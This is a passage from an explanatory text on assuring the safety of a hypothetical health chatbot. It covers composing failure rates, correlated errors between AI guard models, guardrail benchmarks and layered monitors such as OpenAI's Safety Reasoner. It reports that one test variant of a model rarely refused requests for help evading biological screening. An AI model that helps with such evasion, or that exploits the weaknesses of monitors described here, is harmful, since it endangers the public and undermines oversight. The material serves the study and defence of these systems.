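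None of these methods can prove that a list is complete, and people don't always agree on what belongs on it. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes that analysts have traditionally used STPA where people agree on what counts as harm, such as an aircraft crash. But clinicians may disagree over whether consulting a chatbot forty times a day harms an anxious user. The team can at least record which harms it considered, who took part, and when it stopped finding new hazards in further sessions.

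### Joining the parts

Work already described can mostly support two of the integration claims. To show that the contracts match, the safety engineer compares each assumption in the rules' contract with a guarantee from the classifier. This comparison would reveal that the miss rate for minors is untested. To show that nothing bypasses the rules, the software assessor checks that only the guard has the credentials to send messages. Kelly's method also calls for a claim that the parts cannot interfere with each other. Without it, evidence about the classifier running alone might not apply when it shares a computer with the language model.

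The safety argument also needs evidence that the restricted response is itself safe. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, note that even an emergency shutdown can be dangerous in the wrong situation. The Cruise robotaxi's programmed move out of traffic was dangerous in this way. The chatbot's emergency message could give a number that does not work in the user's country, or offer only a voice line to a deaf user. Clinicians should also test the wording on people who are not in danger, because some of them will receive the message when the system restricts a response by mistake.

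Interactions between components are the hardest to rule out. Suppose 100,000 messages arrive evenly over a week, including 200 emergencies, and both components just meet their contracts. The classifier catches 198 of the emergencies and falsely restricts 2% of the other messages, or 1,996. If the rules transfer all these users to a human, the staff receive 2,194 conversations a week, about 13 an hour. If each takes 15 minutes, three people on duty day and night can handle only 12 an hour. By the end of the week, 178 people are waiting, about nine in ten of them without an emergency, and the staff have almost 15 hours of work left.

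Although no component has failed, a user who reads "we are connecting you to a person" may wait for that person instead of calling an ambulance. The team might therefore tell users to call an ambulance without waiting for a reply, have staff sort the queue by urgency, and add a maximum waiting time to the contract.

The queue also affects where the classifier's threshold should be set. The rule owners treated a false restriction as one ninety-ninth as bad as a miss because they thought of it as a nuisance. When transfers are overloaded, each false restriction also delays help for someone else. Lowering the threshold would then reduce missed emergencies but could make the whole service more dangerous.

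### Components from suppliers

If the operator buys its classifier from another company, the supplier holds much of the evidence. Adler and Klaes, of the Fraunhofer research institute IESE, describe a *Digital Dependability Identity* (DDI), a machine-readable assurance case that comes with a component. It links to the models behind the argument, including the risk assessment, the architecture and diagrams of how errors spread. It also includes the component's contract, so the manufacturer of the larger system can check whether the other components' guarantees meet this component's demands.

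Some demands cannot be met by any component. In one of their examples, an infrared camera detects workers near a machine, on the assumption that they are warm enough to be visible. Thick clothing might hide their heat, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what people wear. A bought classifier could similarly depend on the assumption that users describe their own symptoms, and the operator would have to decide how to handle parents writing on behalf of a child.

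A supplier's top-level claim is that its component has certain safety properties. The manufacturer's top-level claim is that the complete product is acceptably safe for its intended use, and the operator's is that the product is acceptably safe in the place where it is actually used and for the people there. A supplier's certificate therefore cannot replace the manufacturer's or the operator's claim.

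Suppliers may want to hide the inner part of their argument to protect trade secrets. Adler and Klaes warn that this has limits, because outsiders may know enough to find counterarguments that the supplier missed. A hidden argument also becomes hard to trust when the component changes. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on models that another company can update outside the system owner's control. The operator should ask for a fixed version and notice of any change, and should count a refusal as a defeater.

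### The objection that safety does not compose

Some safety researchers object to building the argument from parts at all. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that the way parts connect in complex systems makes failure a normal possibility. Leveson holds that accidents can happen when no component has failed, and that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". The chatbot's queue is a small example of how this can happen.

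Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*, whose title refers to a common score for classifiers. They accept that benchmark results and robustness tests are necessary for responsible design, but deny that these establish safety. One of their examples is a model that American healthcare organisations used to find patients in need of extra care. It used healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill each patient was. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, the model systematically underestimated Black patients' needs. More accurate cost predictions would not have solved the problem, because cost itself was a poor measure of need.

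Their account of the Boeing 737 MAX is an example of evidence from one system that did not transfer to another. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had performed successfully in a military tanker aircraft, and presented this as sufficient evidence. The subsystem differed in important ways on the 737 MAX, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. Fatal crashes followed, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year. The chatbot's team could make a similar mistake if it treated a classifier's excellent record on a hospital's telephone transcripts as evidence for its own service.

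Defenders of composition can reply that an argument from parts is valid for hazards that people have identified by analysing the whole system. The survey *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) describes both the view that safety emerges from a system and its surroundings and the view that it follows from the combined behaviour of the system's components. These views are compatible because, even if safety belongs to the whole system, a team that has identified the hazard of sending a leaflet to someone in an emergency can calculate how often this will happen from the classifier's miss rate, the rule table and the absence of any bypass.

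The reply is logically sound, but it moves the difficulty into the hazard analysis, where aviation's record suggests most of the difficulty lies. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification. They attribute all the failures to the validation of the safety requirements, which depends on the hazard analysis. On the 737 MAX, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Engineers seem much better at building conventional systems from specified parts than at specifying what the whole system must do.

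That record may make a system with a learned classifier look safer than it is, because verification of the classifier is far weaker. Bloomfield and Rushby consider current AI unreliable enough to be a significant source of component failures, so the chatbot's team has to consider failures in the parts as well as their interactions. A better analysis also doesn't help if nobody acts on it. Kroll and colleagues argue that in many disasters people knew about the hazards beforehand, but organisational, political and economic pressures prevented a response.

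The separation can therefore support the claim that the chatbot is acceptably safe with respect to the listed hazards, in the stated conditions. Anyone who wants to remove the limit to listed hazards has to defend the completeness of the list, which testing the classifier or proving properties of the rules cannot establish. It would be more honest to include this limit in the top-level claim, where the people approving the chatbot will see it.

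### Who signs for the whole

Even if each specialist signs for the claims within their competence, nobody may be responsible for the queue. McGeorge and Glomsrud avoid this by assigning every link between components to the larger system that contains them. The US Federal Aviation Administration goes further and certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It assesses software as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

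For the chatbot, the operator's safety engineer should sign the integration argument, because only that engineer has to both read the two contracts and talk to the staff. A senior manager who can postpone the launch should sign for the remaining doubts. If a clinic then offers the chatbot to its own patients, someone at the clinic has to sign for local conditions, such as whether enough people are available to take transfers.

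A signature provides little assurance if the signer would be punished for withholding it. Kroll and colleagues recommend creating dedicated high-level safety roles and rewarding habitual critics. They also warn that many current methods shift responsibility for safety onto front-line developers or the people who use AI tools. The safety engineer should therefore not report to a manager whose targets depend on the launch date.

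The people who sign also need a short document they can read. Bloomfield and Rushby expect evaluators to write a *sentencing statement* that summarizes why the system is safe, how confident they are, and where and how people should use it. The chatbot's statement could fit on two pages, as long as one of them covers the unresolved doubts.

### Whether assurance cases improve safety

The evidence that this work makes systems safer is poor, according to *Safety Cases*, a critical review by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins from the University of York, where much of the method originated. The main study they found, by Rinehart and colleagues, relied entirely on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Reports of successful large projects are "little more than detailed anecdotes", and the projects differ too much to compare. It was also still unclear whether companies would widely adopt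 modular cases.

Critics have plausible reasons to expect assurance cases to do harm. Leveson argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and Habli and colleagues take this risk of confirmation bias seriously. An assurance case also costs money that could pay for other safety work. Some researchers prefer detailed standards for each industry, which an inspector can check line by line. Assurance cases leave more to the inspector's judgement. Adler and Klaes report that experts at their workshop saw a need for objective criteria, so that different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case.

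The lack of evidence does not show that assurance cases fail. Habli and colleagues note that most safety activities have never had a convincing test, partly because companies rarely publish their cases and no company will build the same expensive system twice for comparison. They recommend studying how assurance cases change what engineers do, and comparing the results with rival explanations.

The chatbot's team could contribute with very little effort by recording each design change that came from writing the argument, such as the new limit on waiting times. If a year's work on the case produced no such changes, the operator would have good reason to spend the money instead on more clinicians to answer the transfers.

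## Calculating the failure rate of the whole system

Deciding whether the chatbot is "acceptably safe" requires an estimate of how often it will harm people, which depends on how its components are connected. The classifier and the rules work in series, so a user gets the right response only if both work, and their failure rates add. A second guard that checks the same messages works in parallel with the first, so an emergency goes undetected only if both miss it. Their miss rates multiply only if the guards fail independently.

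### Failures in series

Suppose the chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 2,000 are emergencies. The classifier misses 1% of the emergencies, or 20, and a tenth of these misses lead to harm, so two people are harmed. Suppose the rules also contain a mistake: people who ask about one medicine receive the leaflet for another with a similar name. This affects 0.01% of all messages, or 100. If a tenth of these also lead to harm, the mistake harms ten people.

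A miss rate of 1% and an error rate of 0.01% are percentages of different totals, so they cannot be compared directly. The 20 misses are only 0.002% of all messages.

| What the team does | Harms from missed emergencies | Harms from the wrong leaflet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Halves the miss rate | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Corrects the leaflet rule | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The least certain number here is the share of failures that lead to harm. If half of the missed emergencies but only 2% of the wrong leaflets caused harm, the misses would harm ten people and the leaflets two, and the team should work on the classifier first. Testing the components can't measure these shares, so clinicians would have to estimate them by following up users. The total also leaves out harm that occurs without a component failure, such as harm from the overloaded queue for human help.

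Adding failure rates slightly overstates the total if some messages suffer both failures. For an exact answer, let *A*, *B* and *C* be the events that three stages each work on a given message. By the definition of conditional probability, P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*), where the last term is the probability that *B* works when *A* has worked. Applying the definition again gives the chain rule:

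P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) × P(*C* | *A* and *B*).

To use it, the team must measure each later stage on messages that the earlier stages handled correctly. A team that has tested the stages only separately can use a cruder argument. The probability that at least one stage fails cannot exceed the sum of the three failure probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. Therefore

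P(all work) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P(*A*)) + (1 − P(*B*)) + (1 − P(*C*))] = P(*A*) + P(*B*) + P(*C*) − 2.

For stages that work with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.995, the Fréchet–Bonferroni lower bound on the probability that the whole system works is 0.965. If the stages fail independently, the probability is the product of the three, 0.9653, which is almost the same. If the failures overlap as much as possible, it is 0.98, the same as for the weakest stage. The failure rate is therefore between 2% and 3.5% however the failures are related, so the team can use the bound without proving independence.

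The bound is looser when the stages are less reliable. For their care robot, Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers, which give a bound of 0.77. If the earlier layers filter out plans that the later ones would have handled badly, the later layers might succeed with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.96 on what remains, and the chain rule then gives 0.857. Bensalem and colleagues consider estimating such conditional probabilities for AI agents an open problem, because each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it. They also show that strong layers cannot make up for a weak one. If the middle layer's probability falls to 0.75, the whole system's probability of success cannot exceed 0.75, even if the other two layers are perfect.

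### Failures in parallel

Now suppose the operator adds a second guard, and the chatbot sends the emergency message if either guard reports an emergency. By the chain rule,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses).

If two guards each miss 1% of emergencies and their misses are independent, 0.01% of emergencies get past both. If the second guard misses every emergency that the first misses, the joint miss rate is still 1%. A correlation coefficient *ρ* describes the cases in between, with 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. For two guards with the same miss rate *m*, the joint miss rate is *m*<sup>2</sup> + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

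| Correlation between the guards' misses | Joint miss rate | Emergencies missed, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.109% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.505% | 10.1 |
| 1 | 1% | 20 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the guards' misses makes the joint miss rate eleven times the 0.01% expected if they were independent. The rate can also be lower than 0.01% if designers manage to make each guard strong where the other is weak.

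A second guard's value therefore depends on how many of the first guard's misses it catches. A list of words such as "overdose" and "suicide" might catch 60% of all emergencies but almost none of those the classifier misses, because the classifier already recognises messages containing these words. The operator could instead ask every user, before showing a medicine leaflet, "Have you taken more than the label says?" This check relies on the user's answer rather than the wording of the original message, so it could catch the overdose of heart pills even if the classifier missed it.

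Two guards can also fail together because of something they share, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose a spelling corrector changes "I think I od'd" to "I think I odd" before the message reaches either guard. Neither guard receives the most important word in the message, however differently their developers built them.

A second guard also adds false restrictions, because either guard can trigger the emergency message. If each wrongly restricts 2% of harmless messages, together they may restrict almost 4%. Three people on duty could not keep up with the transfers at 2%, so a second guard might reduce missed emergencies but make everyone wait longer for a human.

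### Programs that fail together

Engineers have long hoped that programs developed separately would fail independently. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and follows the majority. Swedish State Railways used a two-program variant to control signals around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed.

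Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported a large test of this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program.

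Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed.

Some of the shared failures came from the same mistake. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 were among the 231. Using two universities did not prevent such overlaps. After studying the faults further, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop the software would do little to prevent shared failures.

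The experiment used one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs and did not show that N-version programming was useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of inaccuracies.

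There is also a general reason to expect shared failures, which Eckhardt and Lee set out in a theoretical analysis: some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 90% of emergencies are plainly worded and each of the chatbot's two guards misses 0.1% of them. The other 10% are casually worded, and each guard misses 9.1% of those. Each guard then misses 1% overall. Even if the guards err independently on every individual message, they jointly miss

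0.9 × 0.001<sup>2</sup> + 0.1 × 0.091<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.00083,

or 0.083%, about eight times the 0.01% that comes from multiplying their overall rates.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the students. The study combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, and 48 passed the initial tests. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Programs in different languages and from different coding tools shared failures, many of which came from parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous.

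Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that followed the majority. Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful even without independence. But the improvement is only threefold, and if failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, so the other 5,452 failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than the average single program. An engineer who picked three programs without testing them together would not know whether their group was one that never failed.

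Extra versions of the chatbot's rule software would not correct the leaflet mistake either. If the specification names the wrong leaflet, every version that follows it will send that leaflet, so voting between versions will not catch the mistake.

Testing can measure a modest benefit from diversity, but it cannot establish a very large one. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse components generally make systems more reliable. But they think it is difficult to show that diversity helps in a particular case, or to estimate by how much, and they call multiplying the failure rates simplistic. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 uses would fail together once in 100 million uses if their failures were independent. Confirming that figure directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 million uses without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification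 of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for life-critical software, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to let engineers take it for granted.

### Correlated errors between AI models

Two guards may make the same errors even if they are bought from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so using better models may not solve the problem.

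These percentages describe which wrong answer the models gave when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong, so they are not joint miss rates. If two guards both fail to report an emergency, they have automatically given the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. An operator who buys two guards should ask each supplier what model its guard is built on. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared errors as correct. If a language model labels the chatbot's test messages, the results will not show an error when both it and the classifier fail to recognise an emergency.

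Forecasting studies have measured correlation directly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this comes from the questions themselves, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) looked at agents running the same model and found an average correlation of 0.68. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

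*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4.

Ten agents were therefore little more useful than one, and a market of ten did no better than a single agent. By the same reasoning, running the chatbot's classifier again with a different prompt would probably add very little protection.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that whether models agree "too much" depends on what counts as independence. Two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than a simple formula predicts, even if nothing else connects them. This matters for explaining correlation, but the chatbot's operator can avoid the question by counting the emergencies that both guards miss. Knight and Leveson made a similar point about their programs, saying that the reason programs fail on the same input does not matter operationally. Supporting a joint miss rate of 0.1%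 requires about 3,000 emergencies without a joint miss.

### A second channel that may be perfect

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a case in which multiplication is justified. It needs a second channel so simple that it may contain no faults at all. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the share of cases in which the first channel fails, and let *p*<sub>B</sub> be the probability that the second channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one possible case. If the second channel is perfect, the two never fail together. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever the first one does. Then

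P(both fail) ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

This works because whether a program is perfect, meaning free of faults, does not depend on the message it receives. Two ordinary guards, by contrast, can both fail on the same difficult message. If *p*<sub>A</sub> is known, learning that the second program has a fault somewhere does not change the chance that the first will fail on the next random message.

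Suppose the chatbot's language model misquotes a dose in one of every 1,000 leaflet replies, and reviewers are 99% confident that the short program that checks quotations has no faults. The probability that a misquoted dose reaches a user is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Reviewers can estimate the first number by testing and support the second by inspection and proof, and neither number has to be extreme. Bloomfield and Rushby say that such "possibly perfect" guards permit very strong claims about a whole system.

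The result does not help with most of the chatbot's risk. If the second channel is also a learned classifier, it is almost certain to miss something, so *p*<sub>B</sub> is practically 1 and the bound is no better than *p*<sub>A</sub>. The rule table may well be perfect, but it works in series with the classifier, so it is not a second channel. The second channel must also be perfect at preventing the hazard in question, so one that checks quotations does not help someone who has taken an overdose.

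Doubts about the two channels must also have separate causes. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that someone has loaded the wrong file of approved leaflets, so that the model quotes from it and the checker approves the quotation. In the worst case, this would make every dose wrong, and the bound would rise from 0.00001 to about 0.00101, a hundred times higher. Checking that file would then improve safety more than further proofs about the program. The calculation covers only wrong doses that get through, so the team has to estimate separately how often the checker blocks a correct one.

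### Combining proofs with tests

Engineers can also use knowledge about the parts to decide where to test the whole. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) present software that combines proofs, simulations and stated assumptions into one probability for a complete system. They tried it on two simulated systems, with eight hours of testing for each.

In the first, an emergency braking system had to keep a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. It measured the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and used the median of the three readings. The team assumed that the radar is accurate when the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser when there is no rain or snow. If two of the three readings are accurate to within 0.1 metres, the median of all three is too. A proof therefore covered the 35% of situations in which both conditions held, and the team simulated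 only the rest.

The second system was a drone that had to fly along a wall without coming within a metre of the wall or the floor. The team assumed that the drone's two position sensors and its response to commands stay within known limits when satellite reception is good and the wind is light enough.

| | Emergency braking | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of situations that the proof covers | 35% | 53% |
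| Probability of safe behaviour, from testing the whole system | at least 91.55% | at least 99.61% |
| Probability of safe behaviour, from proofs and tests together | at least 94.59% | at least 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The braking result uses the Fréchet–Bonferroni bound. The distance reading is accurate with a probability of at least 95.59%, and the team assumed that the brakes work as specified with a probability of at least 99%. The system is therefore safe with a probability of at least 95.59% + 99% − 100%, or 94.59%. The evidence for the two parts is independent, so the combined confidence level is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998.

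The combined method gave the team more evidence about the drone's safety but did not make the drone safer. Neither method found a failure. Testing the whole system produced 1,752 safe flights. The combined method produced 1,738 safe flights outside the guaranteed conditions and counted another 1,980 situations inside them as safe without simulating them.

The braking figures are harder to interpret because two estimates for the same system differ by too much to be chance. When the team tested the whole system, the distance reading was wrong in 220 of 3,594 valid runs, or 6.1%. The combined method found 197 wrong readings in 5,519 valid cases, including those that the proof covered, or 3.6%. The simulated sensors may sometimes have been inaccurate in conditions where the proof assumed they were accurate, in which case 94.59% is too optimistic. The two sets of runs may also have differed in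 some other way. A team that relies on a supplier's guarantee should therefore also run some tests under the conditions that the guarantee covers.

Vin and colleagues describe both examples as simplified and leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. A bound of 94.59% allows failure in up to about one run in 18, far too many for a real braking system. The method may come to require less work. The team wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took a long time, but Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. The proof checker Lean checked all the proofs, so engineers did not have to trust the AI that wrote some of them.

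### When outputs change later inputs

Tests of a component usually take their inputs from a fixed collection. In service, the system's own outputs help determine what it will have to judge next. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, study this loop for vehicles steered by camera. In the notation used earlier for the lane-keeping car, it is

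*x*<sub>t+1</sub> = *f*(*x*<sub>t</sub>, *g*(*h*(*x*<sub>t</sub>, *e*<sub>t</sub>))).

The network *h* estimates the car's state, the controller *g* steers using that estimate, and *f* gives the next state. An error in *h* can therefore move the car towards the edge of its lane, where camera images show the road from an unusual angle and *h* may make a larger error. If *h* is wrong on 1% of stored images taken while someone was driving well, it could be wrong much more often just after its first mistake.

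Peper and colleagues therefore build their model from recordings of complete runs. They divide the possible states into a finite number of groups and estimate a range for the probability of moving from one group to another. Software then calculates the lowest probability of safe behaviour that these ranges allow. For a new environment, they use fresh recordings to estimate how likely the ranges are to still apply. The result combines a confidence level with a minimum probability of safety, for example 90% confidence that at least 98% of runs will be safe. The confidence falls as the new environment differs more from the old one. ScenicProver also simulates whole runs, so its tests can include errors that build on each other.

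The chatbot has a similar loop, because users react to its replies. Suppose someone in danger would send three messages, and the classifier misses 1% of emergencies. A user who receives a calm leaflet about caffeine after the first message may feel reassured and never send the second, so we can't multiply the three miss rates and conclude that the system will miss the emergency only once in a million times.

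False restrictions change later messages too. A student who has received the emergency message for a homework question may learn to leave out alarming words, and may still do so when the danger is real. If 5% of emergencies come from such users, and the classifier misses 20% of theirs but 1% of everyone else's, the overall miss rate is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0195.

The miss rate has almost doubled without any change to the classifier. A test on last year's messages would not reveal this, because the people who wrote them had never encountered this guard. The team needs trials in which people hold whole conversations with the complete chatbot, including some people it has already wrongly restricted. Clinicians also need to review the trial conversations that users abandoned.

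## Applying the separation to language models

The hypothetical chatbot answers only health questions, so its operator could agree on three hazard classes and what each one permits. A general-purpose language model may translate a letter, tutor a child or, as an agent, send emails and run programs. Engineers can still put a classifier and rules around it, but they know much less about which hazards the classifier should detect.

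### Unknown uses and missing context

Nobody can list all the hazards of a general-purpose model, because some of its uses haven't been thought of yet. Bloomfield and Rushby see much merit in making such a model as reliable as possible, but they hold that nobody can assure its safety without knowing the application and its hazards. Testing has the same problem, because developers would need tests for applications they don't know about.

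The guard also lacks facts about the people involved. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, someone asks a model to rewrite a passage. The person may be a non-native speaker improving their own work or a student disguising somebody else's. The two requests can be identical, so a better classifier would not tell them apart. The operator of an application often has the missing fact. Khan Academy, for example, knows that its teaching assistant, Khanmigo, is helping students, and Khanmigo has mechanisms to detect this kind of abuse.

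The checker is usually another language model, although conventional software can check some outputs, such as a word-for-word quotation from a leaflet. In their 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby expect that checking a system built around a language model will probably involve more AI. They ask for AI checkers that are diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. That standard is hard to meet when the monitored system is the most capable model its operator can buy. A smaller model might meet it on a narrow question, such as whether a user needs emergency care, but probably not on the general question of whether an answer is safe.

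### Refusals, guardrail models and rules

People use the word "guardrail" for several controls that work differently.

| Control | What it does | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The main model declines a request because its developer trained it to | The developer retrains the model |
| Guardrail model | A separate model labels a message or a draft reply | The operator replaces or retrains it, or edits its written policy if it takes one |
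| Explicit rules | Ordinary software uses the label to send, block or replace the reply | The operator edits the rules |

A trained refusal combines hazard classification with the decision about outputs, and leaves no record of the hazard class. Using a guardrail model to classify the hazard and explicit rules to decide which outputs are permitted keeps the two steps separate.

An operator who uses several of these controls should test each one alone, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, received several variants of OpenAI's model before its release in November 2026. One early variant had its external biological classifiers switched off, so any refusal could only come from the model's training. It rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, although earlier models tested the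 same way had refused. Variants with the full production safeguards consistently refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

This was one benchmark, but it shows that an outer layer can hide a fault in an inner one. A test of the complete product would have found nothing wrong, and an assurance case that counted both layers would have included protection that the training hardly provided.

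### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

Most guardrail models learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled under a policy, without being given the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models, which anyone can download, that instead take a written policy and the content to be judged as inputs, and return a verdict with the reasoning behind it. Developers write the policy and decide what to do with the verdict. OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model when its judgements matched those of human experts.

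The scores below come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The last two rows show scores for the general-purpose models that OpenAI used to make the safeguard models.

| Model | Correct on every policy at once | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
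| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The first column understates how accurate the models are on each policy. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got all of them right. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used, but with ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right about 93% of the time on each would score around 46%.

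F1 combines recall, the share of harmful content that the model catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. It gives a miss the same weight as a false alarm, but the chatbot's rule owners count a miss as 99 times worse. An F1 of 82.9% could come from a model that catches 99% of harmful content with 71% of its alarms correct, which might suit the chatbot. It could also come from a model that catches only 71% of harmful content with 99% of its alarms correct, which would be dangerous.

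OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a dedicated classifier may be better for complex risks. It also says that the gpt-oss-safeguard models can be too slow and expensive to run on everything, and that their reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy they were given. An auditor therefore cannot treat the written reasoning as a reliable record of which clause applied.

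Whether gpt-oss-safeguard separates the two functions depends on what the operator writes in the policy. "Flag any message that we should not answer" makes the model judge the situation and decide the output in one step. "Label the message an emergency if the person needs emergency care within the hour" makes it a hazard classifier, and a rule table like the chatbot's can then determine the reply. The second policy preserves the split, though it has two drawbacks:

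- The model returns a verdict instead of a calibrated probability, so the rule owners have no score to which they can apply their threshold of 0.01.
- Editing the policy changes the classifier. A pharmacist who rewrites one sentence could raise the miss rate without noticing, so the team would have to repeat the test on 299 emergencies after each edit.

### A topic classifier followed by a second model

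Because Safety Reasoner is slow, OpenAI runs a faster model first. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall pick out content on those topics. Safety Reasoner then reviews that content and sorts the main model's outputs into detailed categories, which helps determine how the system responds. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step so that the system can block unsafe ones. In October 2025, OpenAI described this arrangement as part of the safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and said that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

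The second model receives only the messages that the first one flags. If the first flags 99.5% of emergencies and the second flags 99% of those it receives, together they miss about 1.5%, which is more than either misses alone. But the system restricts a harmless message only if both models wrongly flag it. Two guards in parallel miss fewer emergencies but restrict more harmless messages.

OpenAI sometimes shows the user a reply while Safety Reasoner is still reviewing it, and intervenes later if necessary. That may be acceptable for a rude joke. The chatbot could not do this for the message about the heart pills, because the user might read the leaflet about caffeine and close the window before the review finished.

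### What independent benchmarks measure

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guardrail models from several companies on the same 7,232 prompts. Of these, 5,083 are real messages to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic. Another 1,699 mix human-written and synthetic prompts. The last 450 include 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, which test for false restrictions. Artificial Analysis partnered with NVIDIA, which makes some of the models, but says it conducted the analysis independently.

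Some guardrail models caught more unsafe prompts but blocked more harmless ones, and others did the reverse. Artificial Analysis concludes that none is best for every product. For clinical tools, it advises buyers to look at recall on the harms specific to their field before the average F1.

The benchmark cannot show which model would be best for the invented chatbot, because the chatbot needs a model that recognises when someone is at risk, and most of the tests concern people who might be dangerous. Artificial Analysis wrote a broad policy for gpt-oss-safeguard that covers requests for harmful help and messages that are themselves harmful. A message from someone who took too many heart pills by mistake is neither, so "safe" would be the correct label under that policy.

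Artificial Analysis also kept each policy the same across all the data sets, so the results do not show whether a model follows a changed policy. That ability is the main attraction of gpt-oss-safeguard for someone who wants to edit rules without retraining. The company says future benchmarks should test it, along with multi-message conversations and agents' actions. It scored only users' prompts, so the results provide little evidence of how well the models catch a harmful reply to an innocent question.

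### The guarantee in C-SafeGen

A benchmark score is not a guarantee about a running system. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, try to provide one for a language model with a guardrail model attached. Their software checks the text while the main model is writing it:

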